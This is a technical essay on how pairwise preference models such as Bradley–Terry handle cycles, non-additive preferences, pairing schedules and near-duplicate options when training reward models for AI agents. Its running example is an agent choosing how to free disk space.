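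A second experiment used profiles of college applicants, with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and this time built the profiles around each participant's apparent threshold for ignoring a difference in ability. About 31% of triples were circular, compared with the 20% expected under the best-fitting transitive preferences.

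These experiments don't show how common cycles are, because Tversky chose people who seemed likely to produce cycles and gambles that were likely to provoke them. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the gaps in probability were twice as large.

Tversky also proved a more general result. Suppose people compare two options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages, so that they prefer A to B when

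Σ φ_k(u_k(A) − u_k(B)) > 0

Here u_k is the value of an option on attribute k, and φ_k converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. With three or more attributes, this rule is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every φ_k is linear, in which case the sum is the difference between two total scores. If people mostly ignore small differences in safety but react strongly to large ones, the φ_k for safety is curved, and some set of options will produce a cycle even though people consider every attribute.

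### Coherent orders that add up to a cycle

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that most evidence of this kind is consistent with people having a coherent order of preference at every moment. They imagine an adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearest of three meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building each day, so the nearest place changes. Over a term, the adviser chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle, even though the adviser ranks the three places by distance each day. The same thing can happen when three people with different orders vote, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox.

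Their test asks whether any mixture of coherent orders could have produced the observed rates. For every three options,

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

To see why, take one person at one moment and count each preference as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The left side can exceed 1 only if the person prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C, which no order allows. The average over people or moments therefore can't exceed 1 either. The condition has to hold however the options are labelled. With up to five options, rates that meet it for every triple always fit some mixture of orders, but six or more options require checking further conditions.

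In one possible cycle, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. In another, all three majorities are 70%.

| | 60–40 cycle | 70–30 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) | 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 |
| Can a mixture of coherent orders produce it? | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry scores of A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bradley–Terry prediction for every pair | 50% | 50% |

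Fifteen people are enough to produce the first cycle. Four of them rank the options ABC, four BCA, four CAB, and one each CBA, ACB and BAC. Nine of the fifteen then prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C, and nine prefer C to A. No group of people with coherent orders can produce the second cycle, because three equal majorities that form a cycle cannot exceed two thirds.

The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish between the two cycles. If every pair gets the same number of votes, each option wins half of its comparisons, so all three scores are equal. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people didn't care which option the agent chose.

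Choice rates can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle condition. Rates of 90%, 90% and 70% for A over B, B over C and A over C contain no cycle, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the triangle condition's limit of 1, so they don't fit any mixture of coherent orders.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 sets of group data from earlier studies. Twelve had rates outside the limits, and only four of those violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. They also report that the psychologists Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data from Tversky's gambles in 1985 with a corrected test, and only one student's violation of weak transitivity remained significant. A later Bayesian analysis, however, again supported Tversky's conclusion. For the student described above, the largest triangle sum is 1.15. With 20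 choices per pair, the standard error of such a sum is about 0.16, so the excess over 1 is weak evidence on its own.

Passing the test doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are coherent. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but answers at random much of the time, could produce the 60–40 cycle. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) contrasts the assumption that people draw a new preference order for every choice with a model in which they keep one set of preferences for a while and make mistakes. Showing the same judge the same pair twice in a session helps to distinguish these explanations, because it reveals how often the judge makes mistakes.

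Later experiments suggest that some cycles are real. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered whether transitive preferences with random variation could explain the choices. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambles and found that many people predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity, while many others chose transitively.

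A single score per option cannot represent a cycle, whether the cycle comes from one confused person or from three sensible people who disagree. Someone who needs such a score therefore has the same problem whichever side is right, although the cause does matter when choosing a remedy.

### Cycles among agent steps

In the disk-space task, majority preferences can form a cycle even when each judge's own ranking is consistent. Judges who care most about speed might rank deleting first, asking second and listing last, because a listing frees no space and still leaves a decision to make. Judges who care most about safety might rank asking first, listing second and deleting last. Judges who care most about thoroughness might rank listing first because it covers the whole disk, deleting second because it frees some space, and asking last. If the three groups are the same size, a two-thirds majority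 prefers deleting to asking, asking to listing, and listing to deleting.

A single judge can also produce a cycle in the way Tversky described. Suppose the agent can delete every file that nobody has opened for 6, 12 or 18 months. The 6-month rule frees the most space but is the riskiest. The judge sees little difference in risk between 6 and 12 months, or between 12 and 18, so both times chooses the rule that frees more space. The difference in risk between 6 and 18 months is too large to ignore, so the judge chooses 18.

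In the first case, the developer can find out what each judge cares about and analyse the groups separately, which leaves a coherent order in each. In the second, splitting up the judges does not remove the cycle, because it exists within one person's judgments. If the triangle sums stay clearly above 1 within every group, the second explanation becomes more likely.

Ordinary agent data can't support either test, because most histories occur only once. A developer has to save a few histories, write three to five candidate steps for each, and collect repeated votes on every pair. If different people vote on each pair, the developer needs about 240 votes per pair for an 80% chance of confirming a 60–40 cycle predicted in advance. Showing that a 70–30 cycle exceeds the triangle limit takes about 400. Smaller samples produce false alarms. If people are indifferent among three steps and an odd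 number of separate voters judges each pair, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the conditions jointly and warn that the usual chi-squared test gives wrong significance levels here.

It is hard to say how many cycles to expect. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible orders of three options and found that about 6% produced a cycle. They also prove that if each of a fixed number of judges ranks the options at random, with weights that make some options more popular than others, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. But in that model, the whole population's preference rates follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the cycles come from asking only a few judges.

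### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The simplest repair is to measure how much of the data a ranking can explain. A Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds of each pair into a difference between two scores and a remainder that runs in circles:

log-odds of i over j = (s_i − s_j) + c_ij

Suppose 75% of people prefer asking to listing, 67% prefer listing to deleting and 57% prefer deleting to asking. The log-odds of these three preferences add up to 2.08. They would add up to zero if a single score for each option fully explained the preferences. With three options, the cyclic part of each pair's log-odds is a third of the total.

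| Comparison | Preference rate | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask over list | 75% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| List over delete | 67% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Delete over ask | 57% | 0.29 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

In the ranking part, asking scores 0.41 higher than the other two steps, which tie. When the data include every pair, an option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. The ranking and cycle parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original log-odds, and a developer can report each part's share. Here the cycle accounts for 81% of the total, and the ranking gives very little information about what people will choose.

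Okahara and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses doesn't recover this ranking part exactly. In the example, with equal votes per pair, the fit would put listing slightly above deleting instead of tying them. In the simple calculation, a pair with a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, and a small sample nearly always contains some apparent cycle. Their Bayesian model addresses these apparent cycles by pulling the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. It also estimates the probability that the preferences meet each grade of stochastic transitivity, and it can attribute part of a cycle to measured features of the pair, such as a difference in risk. They tried it on simulated data and on two sets of dominance contests between animals.

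### Models that can predict a cycle

A developer who wants to predict the choices as well as diagnose them can give each option two numbers instead of one. In a disc model, option i has the numbers u_i and v_i, and

P(i preferred to j) = σ(u_i v_j − v_i u_j)

If every v is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with u as the score. A cycle occurs when A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced points on a circle. For A against B, the difference is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, so the model predicts that 70% prefer A. It also predicts that 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A.

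Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that, apart from borderline cases, a disc either ranks all the options or puts all of them in one cycle. If people prefer asking over every other step, but their preferences among the other steps form a cycle, a single disc cannot represent their choices. A sum of discs can, because any table of finite log-odds is a sum of discs, at most one of which is a ranking.

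The general preference model applies the same idea to language models. A neural network converts each response i into a list of numbers, v_i, and the log-odds that response i is preferred to response j are v_iᵀ W v_j. The matrix W is built so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign. This amounts to a weighted sum of discs. The network processes each response only once, whereas a model that takes two responses together has to process every pair.

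Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that a general preference model of any fixed size will fail on some cycles if it also has to represent an option that beats everything in the cycle. Their hybrid adds an ordinary score:

log-odds of i over j = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀ W v_j

The cyclic term is bounded, so a large enough r lets one option beat all the others. On artificial preferences with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, the hybrid learned faster than the general preference model and ended up more accurate.

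Its advantage on ordinary data is small. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same set of preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four.

| Underlying language model | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

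Cycles are also unlikely in a benchmark with right answers, so the gain may come from the extra flexibility. In one version of the hybrid based on the larger model, removing a constraint that the theory requires raised the average by 0.6 points, as much as that version had gained over Bradley–Terry. The results give little reason to replace a scalar reward model unless a developer has already found cycles.

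The most convincing gain in prediction comes from baseball. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, gave each pair of teams its own adjustment to the Bradley–Terry log-odds:

log-odds of i over j = r_i − r_j + θ_ij

With 15 teams there are 105 pairs, too many to estimate separately, so the model sorts the pairs into a few groups that share an adjustment and estimates the number of groups from the data. The researchers fitted it to a random 70% of the games in each of nine American League seasons, predicted the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times per season. The model did better than Bradley–Terry in every season, and its total improvement over tossing a coin across the nine seasons was 2.8 times Bradley–Terry's.

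Both improvements were small in absolute terms. Bradley–Terry gave the actual results a typical probability of about 51%, and the new model gave them about 52%. The adjustments also capture any departure from Bradley–Terry, so cycles may account for only part of the gain. Baseball provides many repeated matchups, with teams in the same division meeting about 20 times a season. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that their model learns nothing about the adjustment for two teams that never meet. Almost all pairs of agent steps are likewise never compared. A neural network such as the hybrid can at least apply what it has learned from similar pairs.

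### When no step is best

Once a model can represent cycles, there may be no best step for the agent to learn. Whichever step the agent takes in the disk-space cycle, most people would have preferred another. The usual training goal is then one from game theory, a mixed policy that no other policy beats with more than half of the votes on average. A mixed policy picks steps at random with fixed probabilities.

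In Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues credit to Google DeepMind, a network first learns to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another. Two language models then play against each other, each trying to produce responses that people would prefer to its opponent's. The solution is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where π and π′ are the two policies. In practice, the training also keeps both models close to the original language model.

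Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by a majority. A cycle among the other responses doesn't change this. In their example, three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth narrowly beats each of them, so the solution always picks the fourth. A developer should therefore check whether one step beats every other by a majority before giving up on finding a single best step.

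If none does, the solution mixes at least three responses. Liu and colleagues welcome this, because a chatbot that varies its answers to questions of opinion reflects minority views as well as the majority's. Mixing is less welcome when the responses are actions. In a cycle of three, each action's probability is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds one half. With the rates in the Hodge example, the agent would ask 34% of the time, list the files 15% of the time and delete the folder without asking 51% of the time.

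This policy ties with an agent that always asks, and no policy beats it. But the calculation only counts votes. It doesn't account for the fact that a user can recover from an unnecessary question but may not recover from a deleted folder. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding, before fitting any model, which steps need permission. If the agent is not allowed to delete the folder without asking, the cycle disappears, and 75% of people prefer asking to listing.

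## Checking whether scores depend on which pairs were shown

The Bradley–Terry model can rank steps wrongly even when people's preferences contain no cycle. The ranking can then depend on which pairs people saw and how often, so two developers could ask the same people about the same steps and still train agents to do different things.

### A wrong ranking without a cycle

Suppose 55% of judges like an agent to consult them, so they rank asking about the old folder above both listing the largest files and deleting the folder. The other 45% dislike interruptions and rank asking last. In both groups, 95% prefer listing to deleting. Asking then beats each of the other steps by 55 to 45.

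If every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores are 0.89 for asking, 1.33 for listing and 0 for deleting.

| Comparison | Actual rate | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask over list | 55% | 39% |
| Ask over delete | 55% | 71% |
| List over delete | 95% | 79% |

Most people prefer asking to either alternative, but the model ranks listing first and predicts that only 39% prefer asking to listing. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not help, because these scores already fit these rates as well as the model can.

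The tests for cycles would mostly miss the problem. Each judge ranks the options consistently, so the rates meet the triangle condition. They also satisfy weak and moderate stochastic transitivity. They violate only strong stochastic transitivity, which would require at least 95% of people to prefer asking to deleting.

### Why the model ranks by average win rate

The error follows from the rule that, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, write this rule as

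w_i = Σ_j m_ij σ(s_i − s_j)

Here w_i is the number of comparisons that option i won, and m_ij is the number of times people compared i with j.

Now suppose every pair is compared m times and option i has a higher score than option k. The model gives i a better chance than k against any third option j, because σ(s_i − s_j) is larger than σ(s_k − s_j), and it predicts that i wins more than half of its comparisons with k. Option i therefore has more predicted wins than k, and since predicted and actual wins are equal, it also has more actual wins. By the same argument, options with equal scores have equal wins. The scores therefore rank the options by average win rate, whether or not the model is true.

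In the example, listing wins 70% of its comparisons on average, asking 55% and deleting 25%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats a proof of this result for reward models and notes that voting theorists call the average win rate the Borda count.

The result also shows how common such errors could be. Bertrand and colleagues constructed a family of examples, including this one, in which the first option beats both others at a rate γ and the second beats the third at a rate δ. The first option's wins are proportional to 2γ and the second's to 1 − γ + δ, so the model wrongly puts the second option first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. If γ is 55%, any δ above 65% is enough, but the error cannot happen if γ is above two thirds.

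A developer might prefer listing, which the model scores highest, because it is less divisive. Few people strongly oppose it, whereas 45% rank asking last. But listing's high average comes entirely from its comparison with deleting. If the developer has already forbidden the agent to delete folders without permission, that comparison is irrelevant, and more people prefer asking to listing.

### Evidence from games

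Bertrand and colleagues tested how much additivity matters in practice on tables of results from many games, most of them between computer programs. They hid 20% of the pairings, fitted several models to the rest and predicted the hidden results. On average, their disc model, which gives each player two or more numbers, predicted better than Elo. The gains were largest in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto and a simplified form of poker. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, using more numbers per player did not improve the predictions, and the researchers could not explain why.

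They also analyzed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft games between people. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted disc model was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) is more favourable to Elo. It also finds that real games depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but it tests how well each rating system predicts the next game as results arrive. Elo and similar systems predict better than more complex ones in chess, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Go and the board game Renju.

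Both findings can be right. A complex model has more parameters to estimate, which is easier from a full table of results than from a stream of games in which most pairs rarely meet. Agent data are more like the stream of games, so a scalar model may well predict new votes better than more complex models do.

A model can predict well overall and still choose the wrong step. In the disk-space example, the Bradley–Terry model has an average loss of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for random guessing, but it ranks the wrong step first.

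### Changing the schedule changes the scores

So far every pair has had the same number of votes. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, consider schedules that compare some pairs more often than others. They define a final rating as one that Elo updates leave unchanged on average. They prove that a fixed schedule linking all the players, directly or through others, has exactly one final rating, which is also the Bradley–Terry fit. They also prove that if the true log-odds are not additive, at least two schedules give different final ratings.

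The proof uses schedules with just enough pairs to link all the players. The model can then match every observed rate exactly, and the difference between any two scores is the sum of the log-odds along the path that links them. When log-odds are not additive, different paths between the same two players can have different sums.

In the disk-space example, the log-odds are 0.20 for a 55% preference and 2.94 for a 95% preference. Leaving out one pair at a time gives these scores:

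| Pairs shown | Ask | List | Delete | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 | – | – |
| Ask–list and list–delete | 3.15 | 2.94 | 0 | 96% prefer asking to deleting | 55% |
| Ask–delete and list–delete | 0.20 | 2.94 | 0 | 6% prefer asking to listing | 55% |
| Ask–list and ask–delete | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 50% prefer listing to deleting | 95% |

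Asking ranks first in the second and fourth rows, and listing ranks first in the other two. In the last row, listing and deleting tie, although nearly everyone prefers listing. The model fits the votes from each of the three smaller schedules perfectly, so a developer who checked it only against the pairs people saw would find nothing wrong.

The paper describes its subject as intransitivity, but its condition is that additivity fails, which happens in this example without any cycle. The theorem guarantees different scores, but not necessarily a different order. A step far ahead of the others may come first under every reasonable schedule.

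A schedule can change the order even if it includes every pair. In the example, asking moves into first place once people see the ask–list pair more than four times as often as each of the other pairs. This can happen unintentionally. Suppose a developer forms pairs by drawing two different proposals at random from the agent's suggestions, and the agent suggests asking and listing equally often. Listing gets the highest score if the agent suggests all three steps equally often, but asking does if deleting makes up less than a ninth of its suggestions. So as training makes the agent less likely to suggest deleting, the top-scoring step could change even though people's preferences stay the same.

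### Pairing options by their current scores

Many systems choose pairs deliberately. Comparing two options with similar scores provides more information than comparing a strong option with a weak one, because the result is harder to predict. Chess tournaments often pair players with similar results partly for this reason, and a developer with a limited budget for votes may want to do the same with agent steps.

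In adaptive comparative judgment, which schools have tried on a large scale, teachers or examiners compare two pieces of student work at a time, and software selects pairs whose current scores are close. The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability, an estimate of the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality rather than chance. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The reliability was 0.95, although the judges had seen less than 6% of the possible pairs.

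In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate reliability estimates. They obtained reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data with no real differences to measure.

This can happen if judges toss a coin for each pair. An essay that wins its first toss is then paired with another winner. If it wins again, its score rises further because its opponent's score was already high. The scores of essays that keep losing fall in the same way. The scores end up spread over a wide range, which the reliability formula counts as large differences in quality.

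Hamilton and Tawn found the same stretching in votes by professional examiners on 150 English essays. With about 14 judgments per essay and adaptive pairing, the fitted scores had a standard deviation of 4.60. When the researchers added votes from a random schedule and a smaller set in which examiners compared nearly every pair, the standard deviation fell to 1.52. An essay one standard deviation above another would win 99% of comparisons on the first scale but 82% on the second.

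Their simulations show that this can happen even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. The pairing method doesn't change the fit to a given set of votes, but adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of votes more likely. The stretching fades as votes accumulate, but scores still depend on the pairing schedule if preferences are non-additive.

The usual penalty on extreme scores did little to prevent the stretching. A different penalty, which acts as if every essay had won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay, worked better. It brought the standard deviation for the adaptive votes down to 1.91. A stronger version brought it down to 1.43 but squeezed the scores from random pairing too much. Hamilton and Tawn also propose simulating the whole procedure from the fitted scores, measuring the average error and subtracting it. This removed most of the bias in their simulations,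 but it requires knowing exactly how the software chose the pairs.

The developers of the adaptive method eventually accepted the criticism. Kimbell reports that they had two panels judge the same set of essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the two panels' rankings was only 0.64. The rankings had correlated at 0.86 and 0.87 in two mathematics studies.

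The developers then changed the software to keep paired items further apart. The original target was a gap of 0.67, where the better item wins about two thirds of the time. They recommended a gap of at least 1.5, where it wins 82% of the time, and at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the reliability figure. Bramley told Kimbell that these changes were sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging.

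Reliability is still useful for deciding how many votes to collect. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They conclude that scale separation reliability can stand in for agreement between judges, provided researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. But reliability measures random error, and the scores in the disk-space example differ because of which pairs were shown. With enough votes, all four schedules in the table would have a reliability close to 1, even though their scores would still differ.

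### When the right order is enough

The best defence of the Bradley–Terry model is that many uses of its scores don't need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a developer who wants the best response only needs a reward model to put responses in the right order, which they call order consistency. If the true rewards of three steps are 1, 2 and 3, a model that scores them 1, 2 and 50 still ranks the best one first.

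This defence assumes that each option has a true reward and that judges identify the better option more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. If so, the preference between the best and worst of three steps must be at least as strong as either of the other two preferences, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. The disk-space example violates this condition, so the defence doesn't apply there.

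Where strong transitivity holds, comparing every pair equally often gives the right order, even if the preference rates don't follow a logistic curve. If most people prefer A to B, then A does at least as well as B against every other option, so A has the higher average win rate and the higher score.

An uneven schedule of comparisons can still rank steps in the wrong order. Suppose there are four steps, and the better step in any pair wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. If people compare only the best with the worst, the third with the worst, and the second with the third, the fitted scores, listed from the best step to the worst, are 1, 2, 1 and 0, which puts the second-best step first.

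Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state precisely what the model learns in such cases. With unlimited data, it finds the scores that minimize

Σ m_ij [p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij) + (1 − p_ij) log((1 − p_ij) / (1 − q_ij))]

where p_ij is the true preference rate and q_ij = σ(s_i − s_j) is the model's prediction. The expression in brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they move apart. The weight m_ij is how often people compared the pair, so the fit is most accurate on the pairs they saw most. With equal weights in the disk-space example, the sum is 0.21 for the fitted scores. The best scores that don't put listing ahead of asking give 0.24, because they make the predictions for the other two pairs worse.

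Pukdee and colleagues checked this with artificial preferences that no Bradley–Terry model could match. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the scores converged to the values the theory predicts. The average error in the predicted preference rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 when the preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model.

The result also applies to neural reward models, which can carry information from one history to another. For these models, the researchers define a measure of connectivity, which is low if two models could make similar predictions on the training pairs but disagree about the options that matter later. They trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general-purpose requests. A model trained on Reddit discussions reached 78% accuracy. Two models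 trained on safety-focused data reached 74% and 75%, despite larger differences between the scores they assigned. Their training data had much lower connectivity to the test data. This evidence about schedules is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in subject and labelling, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

They prove that the Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences in a dataset if, for each history, the preferred and rejected options are drawn independently. Editing a bad step to make a good one breaks this independence, which is a warning sign a developer can look for before fitting anything. For example, if a developer creates every preferred step by taking the rejected one and adding a request for permission, the model may be a poor fit.

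Some uses also require scores that show how far apart the options are, not just their order. An agent needs such scores if it adds them up over a run or weighs a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster.

### Testing a dataset

A developer can reuse the saved histories and repeated votes from the tests for cycles if every pair of steps has the same number of votes. Assigning judges to pairs at random ensures that differences between pairs don't come from differences between judges.

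The first test is to hold out whole pairs. The developer removes all the votes on one pair, checks that the remaining pairs still link every step, refits the model and compares its prediction for the missing pair with the actual rate. Repeating this for each pair shows where additivity fails. In the disk-space example, it would reveal the three wrong predictions in the table above. Hiding a random fifth of the votes is not enough, because the model would still be fitted to votes on every pair.

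The second test is to refit the model under two pairing schedules, most simply by reweighting the same votes. One fit gives every pair equal weight, and the other weights each pair by how often it appears in the real training data. If the developer plans to use adaptive pairing, a third fit can give extra weight to pairs with similar scores. Since the votes are the same, any change in the order comes from the schedule.

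Small samples will produce some disagreement by chance. To find out how much, the developer can repeatedly simulate votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the same number per pair, and run both tests on them. If the real votes produce larger prediction errors or more changes in order than nearly all the simulations, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A few votes can be enough to detect a large failure of additivity. In the disk-space example, with 100 votes per pair, the log-odds depart from additivity by 2.94, with a standard error of about 0.54. Finding out which step people prefer can take many more votes. A developer would need nearly 800 votes comparing asking with listing to have an 80% chance of confirming a 55–45 majority.

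Reward models trained on histories that occur only once need a different version of the second test. The developer can train one model on pairs of steps that the agent often suggests and another on pairs that include a rarer step, and compare how the two rank the steps in the saved histories. The developer can also train two models on random halves of the data and compare their rankings to estimate how much disagreement to expect from chance and the training process.

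If the same step comes first under every schedule the developer might plausibly use, the scores are good enough for choosing that step, even if some predicted rates are wrong. If the top step changes, the developer should remove any steps the agent is not allowed to take, then compare the leading candidates directly and go by the majority. When there are too many steps for that, the developer has to decide which alternatives a step should be measured against and build the schedule around them, so that the average win rate at least reflects a deliberate choice of alternatives.

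## Handling near-identical options

Deciding which alternatives to compare a step against is harder when several of them are effectively the same step. An agent can delete an old folder with `rm -r`, with the delete option of `find`, or with a few lines of Python, and the disk ends up in the same state each time. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that clones are common because a language model's proposals cluster around a few ideas, each of which can appear in many forms. The number of forms in a dataset depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered the proposals as on what people want.

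Luce's rule handles near-identical options badly because it assumes that the odds between two steps don't depend on what else is on the menu (IIA). In the earlier example, where asking, listing and deleting have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, people choose to delete 14% of the time. If the menu has three deletion commands, each with a strength of 1, the rule's prediction rises to 33%, and with ten it rises to 63%, even though people are no keener to delete the folder.

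### Debreu's objection and elimination by aspects

The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit him with anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's model. Debreu imagined a listener choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60% of the time and is indifferent between the conductors. With all three on offer, Luce's rule gives Debussy only a 3/7 chance, or 43%, so adding the second Beethoven recording would make Beethoven the more likely choice. Economists later retold the story with a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. When the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, Luce's rule lowers the predicted chance of driving from a half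 to a third.

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposed a choice process that handles near-identical options. Each option has a set of aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this with the aspects that still distinguish the remaining options until one option is left.

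Suppose asking has one aspect, "the user stays in control", with a weight of 4, and two deletion commands share another, "frees the space now", with a weight of 1. The person picks the first aspect 80% of the time and therefore chooses asking. Otherwise, both deletion commands remain and some trivial difference decides between them. Asking is chosen 80% of the time however many deletion commands there are, whereas Luce's rule would give it 67% with two. If no two options share an aspect, the process reduces to Luce's rule, which statisticians call the multinomial logit model. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the process also follows from giving each aspect a random utility with an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel.

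In a choice between two options, only the aspects that one has and the other lacks matter. This can break additivity. Suppose two deletion commands differ only in that one prints a list of what it removed (weight 0.095) and the other is shorter (weight 0.005). Then 95% of people prefer the command that prints the list. But when the alternative is asking the user first, the two commands are chosen 21% and 20% of the time, because the printed list is worth little compared with the control that asking gives the user.

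Suppose a developer compares asking with the short command, and the short command with the printing one, but never compares asking with the printing command directly. A Bradley–Terry model would then predict that 83% of people prefer deleting with a printed list to asking. Almost everyone prefers the printing command to the short one because the difference, though small, is easy to see, but the model treats this near-unanimity as a large difference in value.

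### Routes around an obstacle

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested Luce's rule on whole trajectories. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route from start to goal. The control version had two mirror-image routes, one going left and one going right. A third route went through the obstacle, so anyone who chose it had probably not read the instructions. The test version added two more routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

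The researchers recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, excluded three who failed the attention check, and showed each person only one version. In the control, 47.5% went left. From this figure, Luce's rule predicts how many go left in the test version:

0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 23%

In fact, 41% did. If people had treated the three routes on the right as one option, the figure would have stayed at 47.5%.

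Only 37 people saw the test version, so the 41% has a standard error of about 8 points. The researchers found that the 41% differed significantly from Luce's prediction and not from 47.5%, but they treated both predictions as exact. Luce's prediction depends on the choices of the other 40 people, which adds uncertainty. With that included, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The experiment favours Debreu's side of the argument but doesn't settle how much similar trajectories compete with one another.

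Bobu and colleagues proposed a model that divides each trajectory's weight by the number of similar trajectories. For a finite menu it is

P(choose A) ∝ exp(R(A)) / Σ s(A, B), where s(A, B) = exp(−d(A, B)² / 2σ²)

R(A) is the reward of trajectory A, and the sum runs over every trajectory B on the menu, including A. The distance d compares features such as length or closeness to an obstacle. The similarity s is 1 for trajectories with identical features and approaches 0 as their features diverge, and the bandwidth σ determines how quickly s falls. If the three routes on the right are identical and completely unlike the one on the left, the model divides the weight of each route on the right by three, which leaves the left route at 47.5%.

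The model's main weakness is that someone has to choose the features. People in the test version slightly favoured one of the right-hand routes, perhaps because it kept a different distance from the obstacle. Neither model predicted this. In a test with a real robot arm, the researchers inferred what people wanted from their demonstrations, repeating the calculation with different samples of alternative trajectories. The new model usually gave more consistent answers than Luce's rule with one demonstration and a small sample, but less consistent answers when the researchers pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people.

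### One option against three copies

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar imbalance that makes a reward model prefer what most judges reject. The researchers collected short answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also served as the judges, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers in about 70% of queries.

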